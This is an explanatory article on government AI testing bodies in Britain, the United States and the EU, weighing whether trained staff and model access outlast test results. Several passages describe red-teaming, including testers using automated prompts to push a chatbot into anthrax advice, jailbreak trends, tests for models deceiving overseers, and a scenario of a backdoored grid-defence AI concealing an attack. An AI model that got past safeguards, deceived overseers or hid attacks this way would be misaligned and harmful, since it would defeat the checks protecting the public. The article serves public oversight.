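# Do trained staff and model access outlast the results of government AI testing?

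## Government AI testing bodies and what they produce

Government AI testing bodies are public organisations that examine the most capable AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. They often test a model before its developer releases it. The United Kingdom founded the first such body in November 2023, the United States followed, and the European Union gave a similar task to an office of the European Commission. Japan, Singapore, Canada, Australia and several other countries have since formed their own testing bodies. Governments pay for this work mainly to find out what a given model can do. The work also trains staff to examine models and gets companies used to giving them access. People disagree about whether the trained staff and the access outlast the test results, which concern models that developers soon replace.

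### Evaluations and the reasons for running them

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards work. A tester might measure ability by giving the model a simulated company network to break into and recording how far it gets. Testers of behaviour check, for example, whether the model deceives the people in charge of it. Testers of safeguards try to coax the model into answering a question that its developer has trained it to refuse.

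An evaluation does not certify a model. The British government expressly excluded pass/fail tests from its definition of an evaluation when it announced its testing body in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). It also warned that evaluations might miss the limits of a model's abilities. A tester who fails to get a dangerous answer has shown only that certain methods failed. Someone with more time or a better method may still succeed.

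Pre-deployment access is permission for an outside tester to examine a model before its release. The developer can then fix any faults the tester finds before millions of people use the model. Early testing matters even more for open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, because nobody can reliably recall those files once other people have copied them.

In 2023 the companies that built the leading models ran most of the evaluations of them, and the department noted that no outsider could verify the results. It also found no common standard of quality across the companies' work. In its view, the companies could not run some tests because these required very sensitive national-security knowledge. Judging whether a model's answer would help someone build a weapon takes an expert who knows how such weapons work, and governments guard that knowledge closely.

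Rishi Sunak, who created the British body as prime minister, said in a 2026 New York Times report carried by The Indian Express that "companies can't be left to mark their own homework." He met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in Downing Street in 2023 and recalled that the speed of progress had surprised even them.

*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press report, draws a comparison with car safety. The American road-safety agency crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and sets national standards. The British and American AI bodies also run tests, but they publish only part of what they find and set no binding standards.

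### AISI, CAISI and the EU AI Office

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, grew out of a government task force announced in April 2023. It began inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In July 2026 the government broke up that department, and its *Machinery of Government changes* announced that responsibility for AISI would move to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister. AISI has no founding statute. The government had promised one in an earlier response to MPs, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. In November 2026, however, *Guardrails for growth*, by the MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, still found no legislative framework for the safety of the most advanced AI. AISI therefore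 cannot demand a model or block a release, and its founding paper gave it no responsibility for release decisions. The committee wants a separate regulator to have the power to delay or prohibit deployment, with AISI supplying the technical evidence.

The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, and by November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Department of Commerce agency. Its tasks come from the commerce secretary's directives and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. In June 2026 a House panel was still advancing a bill to establish the center in law, Roll Call reported in *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

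CAISI's remit differs from AISI's. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center concentrates on risks such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also compares American systems with foreign ones and looks for hidden backdoors in the foreign systems. CAISI works through voluntary agreements and cannot block a release. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 on advanced AI security did not change this. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. A bill that two members of Congress introduced that November would make reviews compulsory, but developers would have to open their models to the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department.

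The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and sits in its department for digital policy. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?*, by May 2024 the Office had begun to set itself up with a mandate to evaluate the most advanced models. Its legal basis is the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, which lets the Commission require documents from the developer of a general-purpose model. The Commission can also evaluate the model itself if the documents do not settle whether the developer complies, or if it needs to investigate EU-wide risks. It can fine a developer that refuses access. Developers do not need the Office's approval before releasing a model, but the Commission can require them to restrict, withdraw or recall one, a power that neither AISI nor CAISI has.

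### A pre-deployment test from notice to publication

In Britain and the United States, a test begins when a developer tells the testing body that a new model is coming and agrees to let it examine the model. Neither AISI nor CAISI can require access, so the developer largely decides how much time the testers get. Under the June executive order, American agencies must design a voluntary framework in which developers may give the government access for up to 30 days before they share a model with other trusted partners. Developers may also decide not to offer access at all. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute*, described reports in September 2026 that the two companies would not give AISI their new models to test.

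If the developer agrees, what testers can learn depends on which version of the model they receive. The public version refuses many dangerous requests, and those refusals can hide what the model is able to do. Developers therefore often give CAISI models with reduced or no safeguards, according to NIST's May 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Testers need a version with its safeguards in place to find out whether those safeguards work.

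AISI tests both models' abilities and their safeguards. In one ability test, a model attempts a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would usually take a skilled human hacker 20 hours. The safeguard tests are sustained attempts to get past a model's refusals. The New York Times watched four AISI experts ask a chatbot, which the paper agreed not to name, for help with making anthrax. The chatbot refused, so the experts used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts until it complied. AISI's team needed about six hours to get hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest chatbot at the time. Testers can use the same techniques before and after a release, so pre-deployment tests differ from later ones mainly in timing. In the United States, experts from other agencies may join the evaluation, and CAISI's agreements allow for work in classified settings.

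The testing body shares its findings privately with the developer. Xander Davies, who leads the AISI team that attacks safeguards, said of developers: "They try to fix it, report something back to us." This exchange can change a product, but every step depends on the developer's consent. NIST likewise refers to "voluntary product improvements". A company that disagrees with the testers can release the model unchanged. The testing body may also pass its findings to other parts of government, including the national security agencies.

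Testing bodies publish their findings last, if at all. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it kept from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive access for safety testing, and it released its findings six days after the announcement. Many other tests have no published results. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that developers had not yet released.

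### What a test leaves behind

A test can leave a government with a result, a method or tool, trained staff, a working relationship with the developer, and an access arrangement. Outsiders can see some of these far better than others, so it is hard to judge a testing body by its publications.

A test result is a finding about particular models at a particular date. In 2026, for example, the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Anyone can read and dispute a published finding like that, but not the results that stay private. In 2024 a committee of MPs asked AISI to disclose which models it had tested before release, what it had found and whether it had requested changes, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *Will UK's unique AI regulatory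 model survive its election*. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-deployment tests, but that total doesn't show which models had the faults or whether the developers repaired them.

American results are even harder to see. The model assessments NIST featured on its website in November 2026 covered DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, both Chinese open-weight models. CAISI can download such models without permission, so these assessments are a poor guide to what it learns through its agreements with American companies. In August 2026, members of Congress began asking why CAISI had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed.

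Methods and tools are the easiest products to inspect, because testers elsewhere can use them. AISI gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that AI safety non-profits around the world have adopted AISI's tools. CAISI publishes guidance, including on the statistics of evaluation results. NIST's news list from November 2026 includes new guidance on handling incidents during training and evaluation, issued under the center's latest name, so the center kept publishing advice on method after its reports on particular models had stopped appearing. Tests that draw on classified knowledge are not public in either country.

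Trained staff are the people who have carried out one test and could carry out the next. The AI Security Institute (AISI) advertises more than 100 technical staff and the past employers of its leaders, so outsiders know roughly how many there are, but they can see much less of the staff's skill. They cannot tell from the headcount whether the people who broke last year's safeguards still work there, or whether anyone else in government could interpret their findings. Ministers nonetheless treat this expertise as an aim in its own right. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, told Computer Weekly that AISI was "building scientific capability inside government".

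A working relationship consists of habits and trust between people. The developer's engineers know whom to call about a new model, answer the testers' questions, and expect the testers to keep commercial secrets. Outsiders can see formal signs of the relationship, such as the research memorandum between AISI and Google DeepMind, but they cannot tell how frank the conversations are. Public accounts conflict. AISI advertises "privileged access" to the companies' development approaches, while the New York Times reported that AISI's researchers receive no information about how the top models are trained and created. The two statements might describe different kinds of information, but readers have no good way to check.

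An access arrangement is permission to examine a model. It is separate from the trust between the people who use it, and either can outlast the other, as when a company keeps an agreement in force but its staff become less forthcoming. In Britain and the United States, the public usually learns of an arrangement from an official announcement and of trouble with it from the press. For example, Computer Weekly reported that in 2024 MPs raised concerns about Politico reports that AISI had been unable to examine some models before release, despite what companies had agreed at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. The European Union's right of access is set out in the AI Act, which anyone can read, but it is much harder to see from outside how often the AI Office uses that right and what its staff can do with a model once they have it.

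## The argument that people and access outlast test results

Supporters of government testing often value it for the trained staff and the access that it leaves in place. In its strongest form their argument has five premises:

1. Test results expire as new models appear.
2. Staff and working relationships carry over to the next model.
3. Outside information is useless to a government that lacks people able to judge it.
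4. A government cannot assemble such people and relationships quickly in a crisis.
5. The capacity is worth its cost whether AI advances fast or slowly.

If all five premises are true, trained staff and access are the main lasting return on the money, and a government should keep paying for them even in years when its tests find nothing alarming. The full argument is a reconstruction. Officials, think-tank researchers and academics have each made parts of it, often while arguing for something else, but none sets out all five premises together.

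### Results expire and the team moves on

Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, took charge of the predecessor of the AI Security Institute (AISI) in June 2023. In AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024), he described the team before its output, under the headings "First, we built state capacity…" and "…and now we ship". The department employed one AI researcher when he arrived, and AISI had more than 30 by May 2024. The report then lists products, including AISI's first published test results and the Inspect software. Hogarth did not claim that the team would outlast the products. He was concerned with speed, and thought a government could keep up with AI only if it could "ship fast and iterate".

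Precise measurements of AI models seem to date within a year or two, while broad findings about how models behave can hold for longer. In May 2024 AISI reported that even basic jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's refusals, worked on the public models it had tested. By December 2025, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time AISI needed to find a general-purpose jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours between one model generation and the next. Models' success on apprentice-level cyber tasks had risen from under 9 per cent in 2023 to around 50 per cent in 2025. Anyone relying on the older numbers would have underrated both the newer models' hacking ability and their safeguards. The broader finding that safeguards can be bypassed still held, since AISI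 could get past those of every system it tested.

Tests also become obsolete, because a test can't distinguish stronger models from weaker ones once they all get nearly full marks. In November 2025, two groups who disagree sharply about AI's future jointly predicted in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* that models would match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, within a few years. A testing body therefore needs people who can write harder tests as well as run the old ones.

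In *Our First Year*, AISI's director, Ilott, and its chief technology officer, Leung, wrote that they wanted tools that could show whether the most powerful models were dangerous and "refresh that answer" as the models improved. AISI's staff spent thousands of hours building the tests, and could then run several testing exercises at once on models from different developers. They evaluated 16 models in the first year. Much of the work therefore went into preparation that served more than one model, which the argument depends on.

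The evidence about relationships is weaker. Kyle said in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* that AISI's work is "rooted in the strength of our partnerships" with the leading companies. In December 2025 the department credited close working relationships with helping companies fix faults before release. In both statements, the government is describing its own programme. They support the claim that good relations help with the model being tested, but a relationship that depends on a few people on each side could end when those people change jobs.

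### Why outside information needs people who can judge it

The theory behind the third premise comes from management research. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) gave that name to a firm's ability to recognise the value of new outside information, assimilate it and apply it commercially. They argued that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows. In one of their examples, students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned another language, LISP, much more effectively than beginners did, partly because they better understood what programming concepts meant.

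Cohen and Levinthal concluded that a firm's research produces new knowledge and, as a by-product, makes the firm better at using knowledge that others produce, an ability they called absorptive capacity. This fits government testing closely, since a test would yield a result and also leave the testers better able to read the developer's next safety report. Cohen and Levinthal added that the by-product matters most when outside knowledge is hard to learn. If anyone could understand that knowledge without special training, a firm's own research would add nothing to its absorptive capacity.

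Information about AI risk seems hard to interpret. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, says that benchmarks often miss important abilities and that analysts struggle to translate a score into a level of risk. A minister who receives a developer's table of scores may therefore learn little from it. Peter Wallich, a former adviser at AISI, made a similar point in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*, saying that governments need the "ability to interpret system behaviour and outputs" besides any new regulation. Bullock (2026), a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, wants laws that require companies to report information about risks, and he wants agencies to develop the expertise to interpret it, since on his account legal powers and skilled staff depend on each other.

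A government could in principle get that judgment from outsiders. The best-known case for keeping it in-house, Whittlestone and Clark's *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), predates ChatGPT. It proposed that governments continuously measure the capabilities and effects of AI systems. Whittlestone and Clark thought the existing practice of convening experts was too ad hoc and slow, although they allowed that it sometimes works best, for example in little-understood fields. A government that did the measuring itself would gain skilled public servants who could advise other departments and build better technical relationships with companies and universities. Whittlestone and Clark expected some of these benefits to be unforeseen. The government could also reuse its measuring tools for new purposes and would depend less on third parties.

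Whittlestone and Clark's paper comes closer than any other single work to the premises about people, but it does not cover access. In a footnote, they ruled out privileged access to companies' information, so governments would examine what an ordinary customer could buy. Clark already worked at Anthropic, one of the companies whose products a government would be measuring. Their case supports a permanent staff, but it would apply equally to a government that never saw a model before release. Others later added pre-deployment access to the argument.

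Applying Cohen and Levinthal's theory to governments is also part of the reconstruction. They wrote about firms and tested their theory on companies' research spending. A firm that fails to absorb new technology may lose its market, whereas a government that fails to do so stays in power and can pay consultants or order companies to explain themselves. The theory's claim that people learn more easily when they already know something related should hold for civil servants as well as company engineers, but its predictions about how organisations invest may not apply to governments.

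### How fast a government can build a team

*Building AI Surge Capacity*, by O'Brien, Williams and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, states most directly the premise that a government must prepare before a crisis. In an emergency such as an AI-enabled attack on critical infrastructure, or someone using a model to design a biological weapon, they write, "days matter; our hiring system typically takes months." They found capable teams in the US government, but many were small and overextended, and most of the relevant expertise lay outside government. The paper proposes a reserve corps of outside experts who already hold security clearances, and does not conclude that the government must keep all the experts on its payroll.

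Cohen and Levinthal give a reason why late hiring might fail even when good candidates are available. New technical staff need to know the organisation's own procedures, needs and contacts. Much of this knowledge is unwritten, and they acquire it only by working there. Cohen and Levinthal also describe an extreme case, called lockout, in which a firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field can no longer recognise the signs that it should start again, and catching up grows more expensive the longer it waits. A government that closed its testing team might likewise fail to notice when it needed one.

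Britain's experience is evidence against the strong form of this premise. In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) counted one specialist with three years' experience of the most advanced AI when Hogarth arrived. Eleven weeks later, its researchers had more than 50 years of such experience between them. In his second report, *Frontier AI Taskforce*, Hogarth put the total at 150 years and said that the research team's capacity had tripled. Combined years are a crude measure, since a few veterans can greatly raise the total, but the growth was still strikingly fast.

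The British team had unusual help. It started with £100 million and was modelled on the government's Vaccine Taskforce, according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. British Progress' *The new AI taskforce should have one mission* describes the Vaccine Taskforce as a product of the COVID crisis, with a protected budget, sweeping powers and fast-tracked ministerial approval. The prime minister, one of the people Ian Hogarth reported to as the AI team's leader, had already announced that Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI would give the team deep access to their models. Access therefore came from political attention, before the testers had a long relationship with the companies.

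Hiring researchers also took less time than preparing them to do useful work. AISI published its first technical results in May 2024, eleven months after Hogarth arrived, although by then it had already tested a model before release. The premise still holds in a weaker form. A determined government can recruit good people within weeks, but it needs months to equip them, and some emergencies will not last that long.

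### Worth the cost whether AI is fast or slow

A low-regret policy is worth its cost under most of the forecasts that experts disagree about. The best evidence that government expertise qualifies is the joint essay in Asterisk. Three of its authors helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems automate AI research and soon far surpass people. When they wrote the essay, their median forecasts for AI that can do virtually everything people can do ranged from 2030 to 2035. The other camp wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, which predicts that AI will spread gradually, as electricity and the internet did. Both camps agreed that governments should build technical expertise to track AI, and can play a part in evaluating models, especially where national security is at stake.

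The fast camp has independently made the same recommendation. The AI Futures Project's *Early US policy priorities for AGI* (2025) lists better understanding of AI inside the US government as the first of two core priorities. The post claims that only a handful of people across all three branches understood what was happening.

Even people who agree that expertise is helpful must decide how much to spend on it. In August 2026, the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, recommended at least $84 million a year for CAISI. IFP was considering the possibility that AI companies will soon automate their own research. It was unsure how much this would speed up progress or how dangerous it would be, so it looked for policies that would be cheap, or clearly beneficial, even if the danger proved unlikely. Noahpinion's summary of the proposals, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*,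 lists state capacity as one of its seven areas. CAISI's funding meets IFP's standard only if the center would be useful without runaway AI. It plausibly would be, because it already works on cybersecurity and foreign models.

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) arrives at a similar policy by treating government capacity as an option, built now to allow a choice later. It recommends avoiding heavy regulation in the short term while building the government's ability to regulate competently if the need becomes clear. This includes capacity for both voluntary and mandatory pre-deployment testing. The option is worth something only if the government can use it when the time comes, so a government that lets its experts go while it delays regulation loses the benefit of waiting.

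The low-regret premise is in tension with the claim that results expire. Results go out of date quickly because AI advances quickly. If progress slowed, a finding about this year's models would stay useful for longer, and trained staff would have less of an advantage over good reports. If progress became much faster, the staff's skills and tools might go out of date as well. A testing team could still be worth its cost in both cases, but its advantage over test results is probably greatest at a pace between the two, when models change often but still resemble their predecessors.

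### A worked example

Some simple arithmetic shows how long each asset might last. The rates here are illustrative and are not estimates for AISI or CAISI.

If a quarter of the staff leave each year, 0.75^t of the original team remains after t years, and half has gone after about 2.4 years (ln 0.5 ÷ ln 0.75). If there is also a 10% chance each year of losing access to a developer's models, that access has a half-life of about 6.6 years (ln 0.5 ÷ ln 0.9), meaning that the arrangement has an even chance of lasting that long.

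Now suppose that staff and access are each useless without the other. Each year the pair keeps on average 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675 of its value. Its half-life is ln 0.5 ÷ ln 0.675, or about 1.8 years, which is shorter than the half-life of either part. The table compares all of these with a test result that loses half its value every six months.

| Share remaining after | Test result | Original team | Access | Team and access together |
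| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | 25% | 75% | 90% | 68% |
| 2 years | 6% | 56% | 81% | 46% |
| 5 years | 0.1% | 24% | 59% | 14% |

On these numbers, the people and the access last about 3.5 times as long as the test result, but they are not necessarily worth more. When something loses value at a constant percentage rate, its total value over time is proportional to its starting value multiplied by its half-life. A test result that starts out more than about 3.5 times as valuable as the team and its access would therefore be worth more in total. A finding that persuaded a company to hold back a dangerous model could easily be that valuable.

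The calculation so far assumes that nobody replaces the staff who leave. A team of 100 that loses a quarter of its people each year needs 25 hires a year to stay the same size. If it makes those hires, and the newcomers are as good as the people who left, the combination of staff and access lasts as long as the access does, with a half-life of 6.6 years instead of 1.8.

A hiring freeze undoes this quickly, leaving the team with 75 people after one year and 56 after two. Recovery takes longer than the decline. If the body then resumed hiring 25 people a year, it would still have only about 82 staff three years later. To return to 100 within a year, it would need about 58 hires, more than twice the normal number. Whether the staff outlast the test results therefore depends heavily on whether the government lets the team keep hiring, which the argument's premises don't cover.

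The example also treats the two losses as independent. If a developer trusts particular testers and is more likely to withdraw access once they leave, the pair will last less than 1.8 years.

### Assumptions behind the argument

The argument depends on the assumption that future models will be similar enough for old skills to apply. Cohen and Levinthal cite the calculator industry, where some firms left the market when electronics replaced electromechanical parts. AISI has adapted to one smaller change of this kind. In May 2024 Hogarth expected a shift from systems that answer questions to agents, which carry out tasks on their own, and said AISI's teams were building tests for them. By December 2025 AISI was measuring the length of cyber tasks that models could complete without human direction, and found that this length was doubling roughly every eight months for some tasks.

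Newcomers must also learn what departing staff knew. In the example, 76 of the original 100 people have gone after five years, so a steady headcount is weak evidence of retained expertise unless experienced staff have had time to teach their replacements. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that some AISI staff call their job a government "tour of duty", which suggests that they never planned to stay. Some turnover may even help. Cohen and Levinthal point to research in which project groups communicated less with outsiders the longer they had been together, which would be a problem for a team that has to follow what companies are doing.

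Staff keep their skills only if they keep testing. The psychological studies that Cohen and Levinthal draw on found that learners who stop practising one kind of problem too early apply little of what they learned to the next kind. A government that wants skilled testers therefore cannot save money by dropping the tests, even if it expects each result to be out of date within months.

The argument also depends on someone in government using what the testers know. Cohen and Levinthal use the term gatekeeper for a person who follows outside developments and translates them for colleagues, and warn that a few gatekeepers are not enough if the colleagues lack the background to understand them. AISI has tried to spread that background. Wallich told GovInsider that training he developed there with a colleague had reached over 400 civil servants. How much the training influenced later decisions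 is unknown.

Experts may also want different things from the public that employs them. A commenter on *The AI Adoption Gap*, a 2025 post that urged the US government to hire and retain technical talent, suggested that people with more technical expertise tend to be less in favour of regulation and more in favour of faster AI development. If so, having more of them in government could weaken oversight. This generalisation is disputable, and it probably fits people who choose to work at a safety-testing body less well than engineers in general. Still, the argument counts expertise as a benefit and does not address how officials will use it.

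Finally, testers need continued access that shows them enough. Wallich noted that testers with early access cannot catch every risk, because some appear only once companies and government agencies are using a system. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) found that technical expertise in advanced AI is concentrated in a handful of companies and that the government is trying to catch up. CNAS wants CAISI to become the federal government's centre of AI expertise, and it recommends that officials plan for mandatory information sharing and testing in case voluntary measures fail.

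## Rival views: published findings, legal powers and borrowed experts

Few people dispute that a single test result goes out of date, but observers disagree about what a government should rely on instead. Some put more weight on published findings and free software, which others can keep using after a team breaks up. Campaigners for regulation and several parliamentary committees trust only legal powers. Some American researchers want the government to borrow experts in an emergency, because it cannot afford to employ enough of them permanently.

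### Findings and tools that stay in use

A single measurement dates quickly, but a series can become more useful as it grows. The AI Security Institute's estimate that leading open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks will be out of date within a few releases. But the institute also measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025, so the two estimates show that the midpoint fell from eight months to five and a half. A government can plan around this trend because the gap is roughly how long it has between a company's closed model gaining a hacking skill and anyone being able to download a model with the same skill. Analysts will still need the 2025 figures to work out the trend in a few years, even if hardly anyone is using the 2025 models by then.

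AI companies also include findings from government testing in their own documents. Transformer's July 2026 article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that AISI found several of the vulnerabilities listed in OpenAI's published description of GPT-5.6 and in Anthropic's description of Mythos and Fable. Readers can consult those documents regardless of who works at AISI.

AISI's evaluation software, Inspect, is the best example of a durable tool. It is open source, so anyone may copy, run and change the code. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators, some of them American, already use it. These users would still have the code if the British government closed AISI. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think Inspect could become the standard for public bodies, non-profits, developers and the private firms that check AI systems for customers.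 A new firm would then have lower costs and could hire people who already knew the software.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri add that this would take sustained government support. One advantage they see for British firms is the chance to work with the teams who are still improving Inspect. Testing software needs regular changes because the models change. Users elsewhere could take over that maintenance, but Inspect would then depend on their staff instead of AISI's. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call AISI's technical staff "its most critical asset", so they do not rank the software above the people.

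Publishing a test can also shorten the time it stays useful. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group that studies data and AI, warned in May 2024 that developers can game a test by training a model on its questions. Testers therefore have to keep some tests secret, which prevents outsiders from continuing them. The institute also pointed out that small changes to a product can unpredictably alter how the model inside it behaves. As a result, a published finding may describe a version that the public never used.

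A series also needs a government willing to keep publishing it. Transformer reported that in June 2026 the Trump administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments. Two people familiar with the center told Transformer that its staff kept testing. In this case the team outlasted the published series, the opposite of what someone who trusted in publications would have expected.

### The case that only law lasts

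The Ada Lovelace Institute argued in 2024 that "a testing regime is only meaningful with pre-market approval powers underpinned by statute." It compared voluntary AI testing to a system in which drug companies set their own testing standards and no regulator can refuse approval. It also cited reports that three of the four major developers had failed to give AISI the early access it had requested to their latest models. Testers who did get access could usually only send prompts to a model and study its answers. They could not examine the training data, which might have shown whether the model was likely to have dangerous abilities that nobody had tested for.

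The institute wanted AISI and other regulators to have the power to demand models, training data and documents, and to block releases that seemed too unsafe. Britain could make access a condition of doing business in a market of nearly 70 million people. This would be expensive. The institute said established safety regulators typically cost more than £100 million a year and suggested that the industry might have to pay fees or levies.

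In 2024 the institute doubted whether the tests themselves were good enough. By July 2026 it was more concerned that good testers could identify a risk and nobody could make a company deal with it. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) summarises a report in which the institute credited AISI with world-class technical capacity, but said it still relied on companies' cooperation and had no connection to a regulator that could act on its findings.

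Parliamentary committees have reached similar conclusions. ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* reports that in September 2026 a committee of MPs and peers proposed a single statutory oversight body with power to impose sanctions. In November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee observed that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access to new models nor action when a company and the public testers disagree about safety. Such action would still not be guaranteed even if every developer kept its promises about access. Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, makes the same objection to people who think AISI already provides enough protection, since AISI can advise a developer to reduce a risk but cannot compel it to. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, argues that an American review with no consequences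 for the company would not be meaningful oversight either.

A law could also protect the testing body itself. Transformer argues that writing CAISI's role into statute would help shield it from political influence, and that the added stability might attract more staff. Such a law need not give CAISI any power over developers. Congress could make the center permanent but leave its access to models voluntary, or it could give a right of access to a different agency. People who say that access should rest on law, as it does in the European Union, are asking for much more than a secure institution.

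Some supporters of legislation do not want the testers to hold these powers. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* favours a narrow law on the most advanced AI, but says that making AISI a regulator "would threaten its status as a trusted, independent technical body." The institute presumably fears that companies would be less open with testers who could punish them. The business committee's proposal for a separate regulator would avoid this, but that regulator would need its own staff who understood AISI's evidence. The institute would also leave technical details such as thresholds and model access to "competent and sufficiently resourced authorities", so a law of this kind would depend on skilled officials as much as voluntary testing does.

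Jurisdiction is a harder problem for Britain. The business committee acknowledged that most developers of the most advanced models are based in the United States or China, outside Britain's legal reach. The threat of losing British customers might persuade an American company to cooperate, but it would have much less effect on a Chinese developer that gives its models away. A British access law could also subject a company to conflicting demands from two governments, since the White House asked developers in September 2026 to withhold new models from AISI.

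California is better placed, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters there. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes recommendations that Governor Gavin Newsom released in November 2026. They are still proposals, but they would require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment, and would let the state order a shutdown in an emergency. Rob Reich of Stanford University, one of the experts who advised on them, had been a senior adviser to the US AI Safety Institute, so some of the knowledge from a voluntary federal body has gone into plans for a compulsory state system.

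British ministers have so far declined to follow. When a member of Parliament asked in July 2025 whether AISI would get statutory powers, the minister Feryal Clark replied that existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). The government has continued to rely on requests. Prime Minister Andy Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation (10 Downing Street, *We need to draw a line in the sand*).

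### Does dependence soften the testers' judgement?

Advocates of legal powers also suspect that testers who need a company's goodwill will go easy on it. AISI and CAISI do depend on developers for access to unreleased models, but it is much less clear that this dependence affects which questions they ask or what they report.

The evidence that relying on AI companies biases government testers is mostly indirect. Hatheway argues that researchers' reliance on corporate partnerships for computing power "shapes what questions get asked", but she is writing about academics. Many evaluators told the Ada Lovelace Institute that current practices suited companies better than they suited the public or regulators. The institute attributed this to commercial incentives, which lead companies to focus on performance and reputational risks, but that explanation mainly concerns companies' own tests. In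 2024 a House of Lords committee warned of a "real and growing" risk of regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control the officials who oversee it. But as the Society for Computers & Law reported, the committee was discussing the race to dominate the AI market and had not found that AISI's judgement was biased.

AISI's record provides some evidence against the charge. Its staff have found major safety gaps in every leading model they have tested, including Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, according to the New York Times report carried by The Indian Express. AISI has also publicised a company's refusal. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that AISI published a letter in September 2026 in which it said that Anthropic was limiting its Mythos 5.1 model to American organisations. AISI probably would not have published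 the letter if it were afraid to embarrass the companies that supply its models.

The developers' documents that list discoveries by the UK's AISI include none by the US's CAISI. Both bodies depend on developers, so that dependence cannot explain the difference. Money is a more likely explanation. According to Transformer, AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff.

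CAISI's silence since June also seems to have a political cause, since the administration stopped the reports. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) adds that officials at the center were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that someone there could alter or mute findings in deference to the industry. A legal right to examine models would not prevent that, so testers would also need a protected right to publish.

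Outsiders still cannot rule out softer forms of influence. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion article from September 2026, credits AISI with having no commercial conflicts of interest, but says that its staff work under strict non-disclosure agreements and discuss their worries only in private. Some testers later work for developers and might not want to offend a future employer. The flaws that companies list in their own documents are weak evidence too, because each company chose what to include. If a developer released a model that AISI had judged too dangerous to release, what AISI chose to tell the public would be more revealing.

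### Borrowing experts for a crisis

*Building AI Surge Capacity*, published by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) in November 2025, makes the main case for borrowing experts. O'Brien, Williams and their colleagues define surge capacity as outside experts whom the government arranges in advance to call in during a crisis. They argue that keeping hundreds of specialists on the payroll at competitive salaries would be too expensive, and that legal limits on government pay would probably make it impossible. The people with the most current knowledge mostly work outside government, where companies build the newest models. A government that borrows experts can also choose them to suit the emergency, whereas permanent posts commit it to particular skills before it knows which ones it will need.

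The paper describes seven possible emergencies. In one, regional operators of the American power grid rely on an AI system to spot cyberattacks. They notice unexplained changes in power flow, but the system reports no problems. It has also stopped flagging a kind of intrusion it used to catch, and a foreign adversary has just invaded an American ally. The operators suspect that someone planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a secret signal switches on. The system may be hiding an attack if they leave it running, but turning it off would remove the automated defence that links their networks.

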